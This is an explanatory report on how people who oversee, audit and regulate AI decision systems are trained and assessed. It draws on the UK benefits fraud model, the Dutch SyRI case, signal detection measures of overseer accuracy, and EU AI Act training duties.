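# Training people to audit and oversee AI systems

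## People who oversee AI systems and what they must be able to do

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Public bodies and companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Legislators have responded by requiring human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk.

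The work falls to people in very different jobs, most of whom trained for something else. An *overseer* watches a system in use on behalf of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work (the *provider* is whoever built it). An *auditor* examines a system, or the way an organisation manages it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. A *regulator*, also called a supervisory authority, is a public body that enforces the rules. Judges and police officers come across AI when they decide cases and investigate crimes.

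### One system, five decisions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since 2021 DWP has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that uses the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model's direct yield is small. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports about 7,000 refusals and savings of under £5 million over three years.

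The employee who opens a referral, the nearest thing here to the deployer's overseer, decides only whether to pay or refuse the claim. She has to notice when an honest claimant looks like a fraudster on paper, which happens because fraudsters copy the circumstances of honest claimants. DWP does not tell her that the model flagged the case or what score it gave. She can therefore catch an individual wrong referral, but she cannot detect a pattern of them, such as the model repeatedly flagging sixty-year-olds wrongly, because these look to her like ordinary cases. DWP nonetheless calls human review "the ultimate safeguard", and its transparency record has "N/A" under required training. That entry may only mean that staff never operate the tool, and it does not show that they get no training in fraud.

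An auditor decides whether the evidence supports what the organisation claims for its system. In the fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the advance, so a caseworker's mistaken refusal can count as a success for the model. An auditor should also check the headline figure, that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud. DWP says it made up the sample from low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because even with no fraud in the low-risk half, the sample's fraud rate would still be half the model's. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction from each group, or reweighted the results, but an auditor would have to ask.

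DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

A regulator has to decide whether the deployer has broken a rule, and what to do about it. In the year to March 2025, the model referred requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. Staff refused about the same share of referrals in both groups, so referral followed by clearance was also more than twice as common among non-UK nationals. DWP found minimal concern of discrimination, pointed out that a cleared request typically took only one day longer, and undertook to retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked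 into possible nationality discrimination in the handling of advances and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The ratios above describe the model in 2024–25. DWP has since supplied a newer effectiveness assessment, which Parliament published in September 2026 with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

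Judges have two separate tasks, and being good at one does not make them good at the other. The first is using AI themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score anchors her judgment, so she focuses more on the facts that fit it and becomes more likely to reach the same conclusion. She has to notice this effect on her own reasoning.

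The other task is ruling on evidence or decisions that AI produced. The Hague District Court (2020) did this in a case about SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government files to pick out people for investigation of possible benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups said SyRI involved deep learning and data mining; the State said it compared existing records using a simple decision tree. The court could not tell who was right, because the State had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. It held that the legislation breached the right to private life, largely because nobody outside could verify how the system worked. The judges had to recognise that the State was asking them to take its account on trust, which did not require knowing how to build a classifier. A judge hearing an appeal over a British advance might not even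 know that a model was involved, since DWP has no separate appeal process for cases the model picked out and the file may not show that it did so.

A police officer decides whether a lead justifies an investigation, a search or an arrest. The Dutch police could ask for SyRI's risk reports when their statutory duties required it, but no agency could use a report as the sole basis for enforcement. An officer who receives a report has to understand that it shows only that a person's records match a pattern, which is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that anyone lied.

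### Four kinds of competence

Each of these people draws on some mix of technical, legal, domain and organisational competence.

The technical kind covers error rates, data and drift (the change in a model's performance as conditions diverge from those in its training data). It includes knowing when a number means little. DWP's model was 49 times as likely to refer claimants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the observations. The figures for ages 55 to 65 are more worrying, because the model referred these claimants 2.8 times as often as the 35-to-44 group and the referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often.

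Legal competence is knowledge of rights, evidence and powers. DWP's assessment treats nationality as unprotected under the Equality Act 2010, although section 9 of the Act defines race, a protected characteristic, to include nationality. There may be an explanation, for instance that "non-UK" is too broad a category to stand for any one nationality, but a regulator without a lawyer's help could easily miss the apparent discrepancy.

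Domain competence means knowing what a correct decision looks like, and official bodies can disagree about that. DWP classifies overpayments as fraud, claimant error or official error, according to whether the claimant meant to deceive and whose mistake it was. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government accounts for Parliament, has disputed part of this classification since 2018–19. When a claimant misdeclares income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though its own files show the income. The NAO maintains in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that these are official errors, and puts overpayments from the failure to consider such income at £62 million in 2025–26. Anyone who grades a fraud model's hits and misses also needs to decide first how to classify overpayments, although this dispute is not about the advances model.

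Organisational competence is having the authority and the time to override an AI system. Calling this a competence stretches the word a little, since much of it depends on the post rather than the person who holds it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence a system but make no difference, such as a broken stop button. They also point out that having to file a report after every override can discourage people from overriding the system.

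Few people have all four. A benefits caseworker may know the entitlement rules thoroughly but never have compared error rates between groups. A data scientist may have the opposite gap, and neither may have the power to suspend the model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) filled in a template for describing oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that detailed answers required experts in the work, experts in the technology, and experts in AI governance and ethics. Expertise can also fade, because staff who rely on a system get less practice at the task they are supposed to check. Training therefore has to cross disciplines, but it need not make everyone an expert in all of them. A more realistic aim is for each person to recognise a problem outside their own field and put a usable question to someone who can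 answer it.

### What oversight needs besides training

*Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a summer 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In it, Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They say that when the overseer's job is to catch errors, effectiveness depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available intervention works.

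A weakness in any one of these limits what the others can achieve. In a hypothetical case where half of a system's errors leave a visible trace, overseers spot half of those, and overrides take effect 80% of the time, oversight stops 20% of errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). A course that taught overseers to spot 90% of the visible errors would raise the total to 36%. No course for overseers could raise it above 40%, and further gains would depend on whoever designs the system and whoever runs the office.

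The framework breaks these conditions down further into parts, only some of which training can improve. To monitor a system, an overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. Training helps with noticing and interpreting, but not when the information is missing, for example because nobody kept an error log. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. Training builds the skill and perhaps the willingness, but management grants the authority.

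Sterz and colleagues, whose work the Dagstuhl group built on, say an overseer needs power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. They think training could in principle support all four. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, adds that a motivating and satisfying job makes the right intentions more likely. These claims rest on careful reasoning, and no trial has yet shown that oversight built to the framework works better than oversight built some other way.

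Gaube and colleagues also separate layers of oversight. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look at results in aggregate and can have the model retrained, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. These layers explain DWP's seemingly odd decision to withhold information from its caseworkers. Caseworkers handle single cases, while analysts are responsible for finding patterns across them. This arrangement works only if the analysts do look for patterns and if what caseworkers learn reaches them.

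DWP hides the score because it is concerned about human bias. One such bias, *automation bias*, is relevant to every role described here. It is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she sees a high fraud score and refuses an advance, although the tenancy papers in front of her are in order. A supervisor checking the day's payments makes an error of omission when he passes a request made with a stolen identity because it got a low score and no warning appeared. A good system makes the problem worse. Sterz and colleagues note that when the machine is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that they become careless after a long spell without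 bad consequences.

DWP's design addresses both forms without relying on a training course. Caseworkers never see the score, so they cannot defer to it, though they may still guess that a case reached them for a reason. DWP also sends staff a random sample of low-scoring requests, which gives them a chance to find fraud that the model missed.

### Training apart, training together and working to a protocol

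Organisations that want better oversight have roughly three options, which they often combine. One is *single-agency training*, which an organisation or profession designs for its own members and gives only to them. DWP, for example, can teach its caseworkers from its own files, covering its rules of evidence and the frauds it typically sees in more detail than a judge would need.

A *shared curriculum* is one course of study that members of several agencies or professions take, together or in parallel. It could give them a common language. "Correct referral", as DWP uses the term, means that an employee refused the payment, but a judge might take it to mean that someone proved fraud. If the auditor, the regulator and the judge have all learned to ask how an organisation established that its system was right, a finding by one of them is more likely to be understood correctly by the others.

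A *joint protocol* is an agreed procedure that sets out which agency or person does what, in what order, and who is told. It helps people hand over problems, though it need not make any of them more skilled. When a caseworker suspects that older claimants keep turning up for no good reason, a protocol gives her someone to tell and obliges that person to respond. Gaube and colleagues describe the opposite situation in their hiring case, where two formally designated overseers each risked leaving the problem to the other.

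SyRI's rules, set out in Dutch law, worked as a protocol of this kind. Agencies that wanted to use the system applied jointly to the minister, who had their files linked and sent back risk reports. The agencies investigated and had to report their results to the minister within 20 months of the project's start. Police and prosecutors could request a report but not a run of the system. Reporting the results back could have exposed false alarms, and a course for individual officials would not have created that step. The procedure did not save SyRI, however. Every agency knew its role, but the Hague court still had no way to check the model the procedure relied on.

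## How to measure whether oversight training worked

An organisation that trains its overseers needs to know whether they now catch more of the system's mistakes. It can't assume that they do, because Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of such training seem inconsistent. The question is also harder to answer because people can mean several different things when they say a course "worked".

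### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Evaluators commonly borrow their terms from Donald Kirkpatrick, a professor at the University of Wisconsin. EBSCO traces his scheme to the 1950s, when he was writing his doctoral thesis. Kirkpatrick divided evaluation into four parts, which most people call levels, although he preferred "steps", as KnowledgeJump's *Kirkpatrick's Four Level Evaluation Model* points out. Suppose a benefits office trains caseworkers to check an AI system's recommendations:

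- *Reaction* is what the trainees thought of the course. The caseworkers fill in a form and rate it 4.6 out of 5.
- *Learning* is what they know or can do at the end of it. They go through a set of old cases and pick out the wrong recommendations.
- *Behaviour* is what they do differently at work. Three months later, they open the tenancy papers before accepting a recommendation to refuse a claim.
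- *Results* are what changes for the organisation and the public. The office refuses fewer honest claimants and pays fewer fraudulent ones.

Meta-analyses of training studies have found that scores at different levels of evaluation correlate only weakly, with little evidence that success at one level causes success at the next. A good score on the feedback form is therefore weak evidence of good results later. A caseworker can enjoy a lively course and learn nothing from it, or learn to spot errors and then return to a daily quota that leaves no time to look for them. If the office can only use a feedback form, it should at least ask whether the course was useful for the job, because those answers correlate more strongly with later performance than answers about enjoyment do.

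Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, found that the average effect of workplace training was between 0.60 and 0.63 standard deviations at every level. These similar averages aren't evidence for the chain, because averages can match across levels even if the courses that taught people most were not the ones that changed their work. The averages also rest on very different amounts of evidence, with 234 estimates for learning and 26 for results.

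### Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy

Trainers can assess a course with existing questionnaires on AI literacy, which is the knowledge and skill to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a review by Lintner that found 16 such questionnaires by mid-2024. Thirteen asked people to rate themselves, and three were tests with right and wrong answers. Researchers have since published several more tests of this kind.

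Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both a self-rating and a test. The self-rating asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". One test question asked which of four tasks suited a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied, and the correct answer was brainstorming. The correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores.

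Other studies have found even less agreement. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) gave AICOS, a new 51-question test, to 514 people in Germany. Their scores correlated at 0.58 with their answers to questions from earlier tests, but at only 0.04 with their self-ratings. Verí pooled this result with two similar ones and got an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). However, all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale, so the near-zero average may reflect that scale more than self-rating in general. One of the studies also supplies 77% of the weight, and its published p-value does not fit its correlation and sample size. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 among students, which would mean that the more confident ones tended to know less, but its p-value of about 0.21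 implies a sample of roughly a dozen.

People both overrate and underrate themselves. Zhang and colleagues found a group of 43 teachers with high self-ratings and weaker test scores, and another of 59 with low self-ratings and near-average scores. When they split the sample by experience, a group that mildly overrated itself appeared only among teachers who had already studied AI literacy. Their discussion section, however, describes overestimation as milder among experienced teachers than among inexperienced ones, which is hard to reconcile with their results. If the results are right, a course may raise confidence faster than knowledge, although a single survey can't rule out that confident people are more likely to take courses. Some people trained to match faces have wrongly believed that they improved, and a before-and-after self-rating would count them as successes.

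Tests are better evidence, but most of them measure knowledge about AI, and an overseer who knows a lot about AI can still approve a bad recommendation. Verí found no validated test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. Such a test would have to show, for example, whether the person accepts the agent's own report as proof that it ran the required checks. Measures closer to the work do better. In a US Navy robotics course that Verí discusses, a scenario modelled on the job revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did. Self-reports about habits also have some value. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about how they verify AI answers were also more accurate at fact-checking claims with a chatbot's help.

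### Seeded errors and signal detection

The direct way to test whether overseers catch errors is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among real or realistic cases. The evaluator collects cases whose correct outcome is known, makes sure that the AI output is wrong in some of them, mixes these with the rest and records which outputs the overseer rejects. The seeded errors have to resemble mistakes the system really makes, since an absurd recommendation tests very little. The evaluator also needs an independent source for the correct outcome. DWP's standard, an employee's refusal, would not work here because the employee's judgment is being tested.

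Counting the errors caught isn't enough, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch them all. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart from how ready she is to report one of them. It needs two proportions: H, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects (the hit rate), and F, the share of right outputs that she rejects (the false alarm rate). From these come two measures:

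d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. *Sensitivity*, d′, is 0 for someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The *response criterion*, c, measures her general reluctance to reject outputs, so it falls as she becomes more suspicious.

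In an invented example, an overseer reviews 200 cases before a course and another 200 after it. In each set, the AI output is wrong in 20 cases and right in 180.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 180) | 18 | 45 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 170 | 147 |

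Before the course, z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is −0.253 + 1.282 = 1.03 and c is (0.253 + 1.282)/2 = 0.77. After the course, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is 0.93 and c is 0.21.

The course made the overseer more suspicious but not more discerning. Her d′ fell slightly, while c fell a lot. Her hit rate rose from 40% to 60%, so the course would look like a success if only the hit rate were reported. If every error she catches leads to a correct decision and every wrongful rejection to a wrong one, her correct decisions fall from 170 (8 + 162) to 147 (12 + 135).

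An overseer who approved everything would get 180 right, so the number of correct decisions can't be the only standard either. The harm done by each kind of error also matters. The trainee catches four more wrong outputs but makes 27 more wrongful rejections, which is worthwhile if a missed error does at least seven times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That could well be true when the error would send someone to prison. It might also be true when a rejection only triggers a second look, although the office would then have to re-examine 57 cases instead of 26. Even so, a manager who wanted more rejections could have got them by telling the overseer to be more cautious, without paying for a course.

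### What a sound evaluation needs

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on a closely related task. The researchers asked 32 US government intelligence analysts to judge 40 images each as real or AI-generated, gave them 30 minutes of training on the telltale flaws of generated images, and then showed them 40 more. Half the analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after it, while the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. This let the researchers compare trained and untrained judgments of the same images, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for progress.

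Kamali and colleagues' figures suggest that training raised analysts' accuracy by five or six percentage points, mostly through better judgments of AI-generated images. On the same images, untrained analysts judged 72% of set A and 68% of set B correctly, while trained analysts judged 78% and 73% correctly. The same comparison gives a gain of about eight points for AI-generated images and three for real ones. The paper instead reports a 9-point gain and attributes it chiefly to analysts no longer mistaking real images for fakes. That number comes from a regression term that compares the improvement of the two groups. Both groups were trained, so the effect of training cancels out, and the term mainly reflects how much easier one set of images was than the other.

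Their signal detection analysis avoids this problem by averaging over the two orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) and c fell by 0.12, though the drop in c could easily be chance. So the analysts, unlike the invented trainee, probably did become more discerning.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the course, because every analyst took it. People may do better in a second round because they have had practice. A *control group* that does both rounds without the training would show how much of the gain comes from practice. For a stricter test, evaluators can give the control group a *comparison course* of equal length on another subject, such as record-keeping. Both groups then get the same break and the same attention from an instructor, and both feel that they are expected to improve. Evaluators should assign people to the courses at random, since volunteers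 may be better or keener to begin with. A randomised trial of AI training for judges in Pakistan shows that working institutions can do this.

About half the images in the experiment were fakes. Few deployed systems are wrong half the time, and training that helps at that error rate can do harm when errors are rarer. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier training by Chen and colleagues that improved detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real ones by 5 points. That is a clear gain when half the images are fake, but among 1,000 images with ten fakes, people would catch about two more fakes and reject about 50 more real images. Frequent errors also keep people alert, so the test can't measure how careless they become when a system is nearly always right.

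However, a small test with a realistic error rate contains hardly any errors, which makes changes in the hit rate hard to measure. Even with the 20 errors among 200 cases in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the hit rate runs from about −10 to +50 points. The margin on the change in d′ is about ±0.85, so the drop from 1.03 to 0.93 is almost no evidence of a real change. Only the rise in wrongful rejections is clearly more than chance, because it is measured on 180 cases.

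If the system were wrong 1% of the time, a set of 200 cases would contain two errors on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. An overseer who faces two errors can have a hit rate of only 0%, 50% or 100%. At 0% or 100%, z is infinite, and d′ can't be calculated without an artificial correction. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%, an evaluator needs roughly 100 errors in each round of testing. At a 1% error rate, that takes about 10,000 cases per round.

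No single overseer can take such a long test, but 50 overseers could complete it together by reviewing 200 cases each. Evaluators could then judge whether the course works on average, but they would learn very little about any individual. To certify individuals, they will need to plant errors more often than errors occur in practice, which may inflate scores. One compromise is to measure d′ with a test that contains many errors, and to use a long test with few errors to check whether overseers stay attentive.

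The analysts took their second test straight after the training, when the material was fresh. Kamali and colleagues mention a Facebook campaign on spotting false news that improved Americans' ability to tell true stories from false ones by 26.5%, but the effect did not last. A retest after several months, on cases the trainees have not seen, would show how much they have retained. It should include errors from the version of the system then in use, since people who trained on an older version may miss the newer one's mistakes.

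Even a good delayed test measures learning in Kirkpatrick's sense, not behaviour at work. The analysts could study each image for as long as they liked, and they knew they were being tested. Overrides can be counted at work, but they can rise without any improvement in judgment, as they did when the invented trainee's rejections went from 26 to 57. Missed errors are harder to count because nobody records them. An organisation can find some by having a second person re-examine a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. It can also add seeded errors to the live queue, provided that someone removes them before they affect a real claimant or patient.

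### How financial supervisors assess their own training

Financial supervisors, the authorities that oversee banks and insurers, have to train staff to use AI and to examine how firms use it. *Smart supervision* (Crisanto, Ehrentraud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, describes how nine of these authorities train their staff. It draws on a survey in early 2025 that covered technology training in general as well as AI.

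Most of the methods Crisanto and colleagues describe are at the lower levels of Kirkpatrick's scheme or rely on opinion. The European Central Bank uses surveys and targeted interviews. The Bank of Ghana uses performance appraisals, managers' feedback and evaluations collected after each course. Managers' feedback can capture behaviour at work, but a manager who sees more objections to a bank's model may not know whether the objections are good. Peru's supervisor compares staff's gains in competence with their career progression. That measure is partly circular where training itself counts towards promotion, as Crisanto and colleagues say it often does.

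The central bank of the Philippines has begun to check whether staff trained in AI and machine learning go on to build useful tools, whether the tools save time and whether the intended users use them. These checks suit staff who build or use AI, but they don't measure whether the training met its other purpose, which is to prepare supervisors to judge the AI systems of the firms they oversee. A supervisor could write an excellent program for sorting bank reports and still miss a serious fault in a bank's credit model.

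Crisanto and colleagues say training is difficult to evaluate because time passes between a course and the use of what it taught, and because the outcomes are often subjective and hard to quantify. They suggest testing staff before and after training, linking training to departmental targets, and checking whether spending on staff goes along with better performance by the institution. So many other things affect an authority's performance that the spending comparison is unlikely to reveal much about a course. Before-and-after tests are more promising, although the paper doesn't specify seeded errors or a control group for them. Both would be fairly easy to add. An authority that can train only half its supervisors this year could choose them by lot and test everyone on the file of a fictional bank's credit model with known faults in it. It could then test both halves again on a new file six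 months later, before the second half takes the course.

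## What EU law requires of overseers and supervisory authorities

Financial supervisors largely decide for themselves how to train their staff in AI, but EU law sets some requirements. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes training duties that vary widely in strength. Article 4 covers everyone who works with an AI system on an organisation's behalf. Articles 14 and 26 concern the overseers of high-risk systems, and Article 70 concerns the staff of the authorities that enforce the Act. In July 2026, an amending law weakened Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26.

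### AI literacy for all staff

As first enacted, Article 4 required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy of their staff" (SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, which reproduces the text from the EU's Official Journal). They had to consider what their staff already knew, where they would use the system and which people it would affect. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025 to systems at every level of risk, including a chatbot that a town hall uses to draft letters.

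The Act's definition of AI literacy covers informed use and awareness of risks but does not mention the ability to catch a system's mistakes. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition on its *AI literacy* page.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of legislative changes called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported that the proposal would have replaced the duty in Article 4 and left the Commission and national governments to encourage organisations to train their staff. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The text they agreed on keeps a duty on organisations but weakens it. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised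 rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.

The outcome is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Governments and the European Commission must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission had already been collecting examples of training, but it warned on its *AI talent, skills and literacy* page that copying them did not automatically create a presumption of compliance with the old Article 4.

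The European Parliament and Council explain the change in recital 8 of the law's preamble. They argue that strict obligations do not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burden smaller firms, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law demands it. The argument about burden is the most persuasive. A bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot could hardly know what "a sufficient level" meant for its counter staff, and might have bought a course just to be safe. However, the recital gives no figures, and the old wording required a firm only to do its best in light of how its staff used AI, so the bakery probably had to do very little. The argument about strategic priority is weaker, because a legal duty matters most for organisations that do not treat training as a priority.

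In its publication *EU AI Act* (2026), the German course platform KI-Campus, which has an interest in demand for training, welcomed the fact that the duty survived. A better reason to have wanted the stronger wording is that the Act contains no other general training duty for systems outside the high-risk class. Even so, the change in wording may have weakened oversight less than it seems, because staff could have reached a "sufficient level" on most existing tests without anyone checking whether they could spot a bad recommendation.

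### Overseers of high-risk systems

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
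- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, which could include training. The item on automation bias is modest because it covers only awareness, and an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

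Article 26(2), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An overseer must therefore be competent, whereas Article 4 only obliges her employer to help her learn. The new sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy applies only to the Article 4 obligation, so deployers can't rely on it here. Article 26(2) also requires authority and support, which a course can't provide.

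The word "necessary" is hard to apply because the Act sets no minimum training hours, syllabus or examination for overseers. The 2026 amendments add Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines, so a more precise standard may follow.

The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, allows the two to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. An automatic entry in the system's log can be enough to record their checks.

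The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament could therefore exempt all of the country's police forces, though a force can't exempt itself because it finds the second check inconvenient. The exception removes only the need for two separate checks, so Article 26(2) would still require the police to assign oversight to someone with suitable training.

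The amendments treat AI in physical products differently. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and there it may limit several of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. High-risk AI in machinery, however, now falls almost entirely outside the Act's direct rules. The Commission must add the substance of Article 14 to machinery law by August 2028, but the amending regulation does not require it to do the same for Article 26(2). A factory's duty to train the people who watch such a machine would then have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

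### When the high-risk duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in Recital 40 are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until December 2027, therefore, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's main training requirement, even for people who oversee high-risk systems.

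Some deployers will have longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029, identical to one first sold in 2027, and have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign trained overseers to it. Deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

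### A syllabus for regulators

Article 70(3) lists what the staff of national authorities must know: AI technologies, data and data computing, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and legal requirements. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this paragraph. In Article 70, they changed only paragraph 8, which covers the advice that authorities may give.

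The sensible reading is that an authority's staff must cover these fields between them, though the text could be read as requiring every employee to know them all. Staff must be "permanently available", so an authority could not rely entirely on consultants hired for one case. Governments must review the competence requirements every year. Every two years, they must also report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff and say whether these are adequate. The next reports are due by August 2027. The Act leaves open how staff should acquire the expertise, whether through each authority's own courses or through joint programmes.

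Training for supervisory authorities has little effect until there are staff to take it. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most member states were behind schedule in designating their authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*.

The list in Article 70(3) also omits medicine, psychology and expertise in assessing training. An inspector who enforces Article 26(2) in a hospital has to judge whether a radiologist is competent to oversee a scan-reading system, which takes some knowledge of radiology and of how people behave when they rely on machines. An authority may hire people with this knowledge, but it can cover every field on the list without them.

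Procedures for cooperation may fill part of the gap. Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can ask the market surveillance authority (the regulator for AI systems in use and on sale) for documents about a system. If necessary, the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay, and the two bodies must assist each other. Similarly, a national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system if it has good grounds for suspicion and the system is one for which the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole responsibility. These include many systems that a single company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers. Both procedures are effectively joint protocols, but an official at the equality commission still needs enough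 training to know which documents to request.

### What an inspector could verify

An inspector checking whether a deployer has met its training duty could look at attendance records, test scores or performance at work. How useful each is as evidence seems to depend on how the duty is worded.

| Wording | Attendance records | Test scores | Performance at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 as enacted ("ensure … a sufficient level") | Show effort, but not the level reached | Bear directly on the level, although the Act set no pass mark | Relevant, but hard to tie to "literacy" |
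| Article 4 since July 2026 ("take measures to support") | Probably enough, if the course suits the staff and the system | One employee's low score is not a breach | Not required |
| Article 26(2) ("necessary competence, training and authority") | Cover training only | Some evidence of competence | Best evidence of competence |

The new Article 4 is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a course took place and whether its content fits the job. But a deployer could pass this inspection even if its staff learned nothing from the course. Under the old wording, the inspector could at least have asked how the deployer knew that its staff had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy.

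As evidence of compliance with Article 26(2), deployers may offer even less than an attendance list. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the professional association IAPP, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart may show who is responsible for a system, but it doesn't show that the person can recognise a wrong output or has the time to look for one.

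Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe regulators as having to choose between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. When a system is rarely wrong, a proper test takes thousands of cases, far more than an inspector could run on a visit. A deployer could instead plant errors throughout the year, and the inspector could check how the deployer chose and scored them. The inspector could also ask an overseer to explain a recent output and show how they would override it, which would test the overseer's authority as well as their knowledge.

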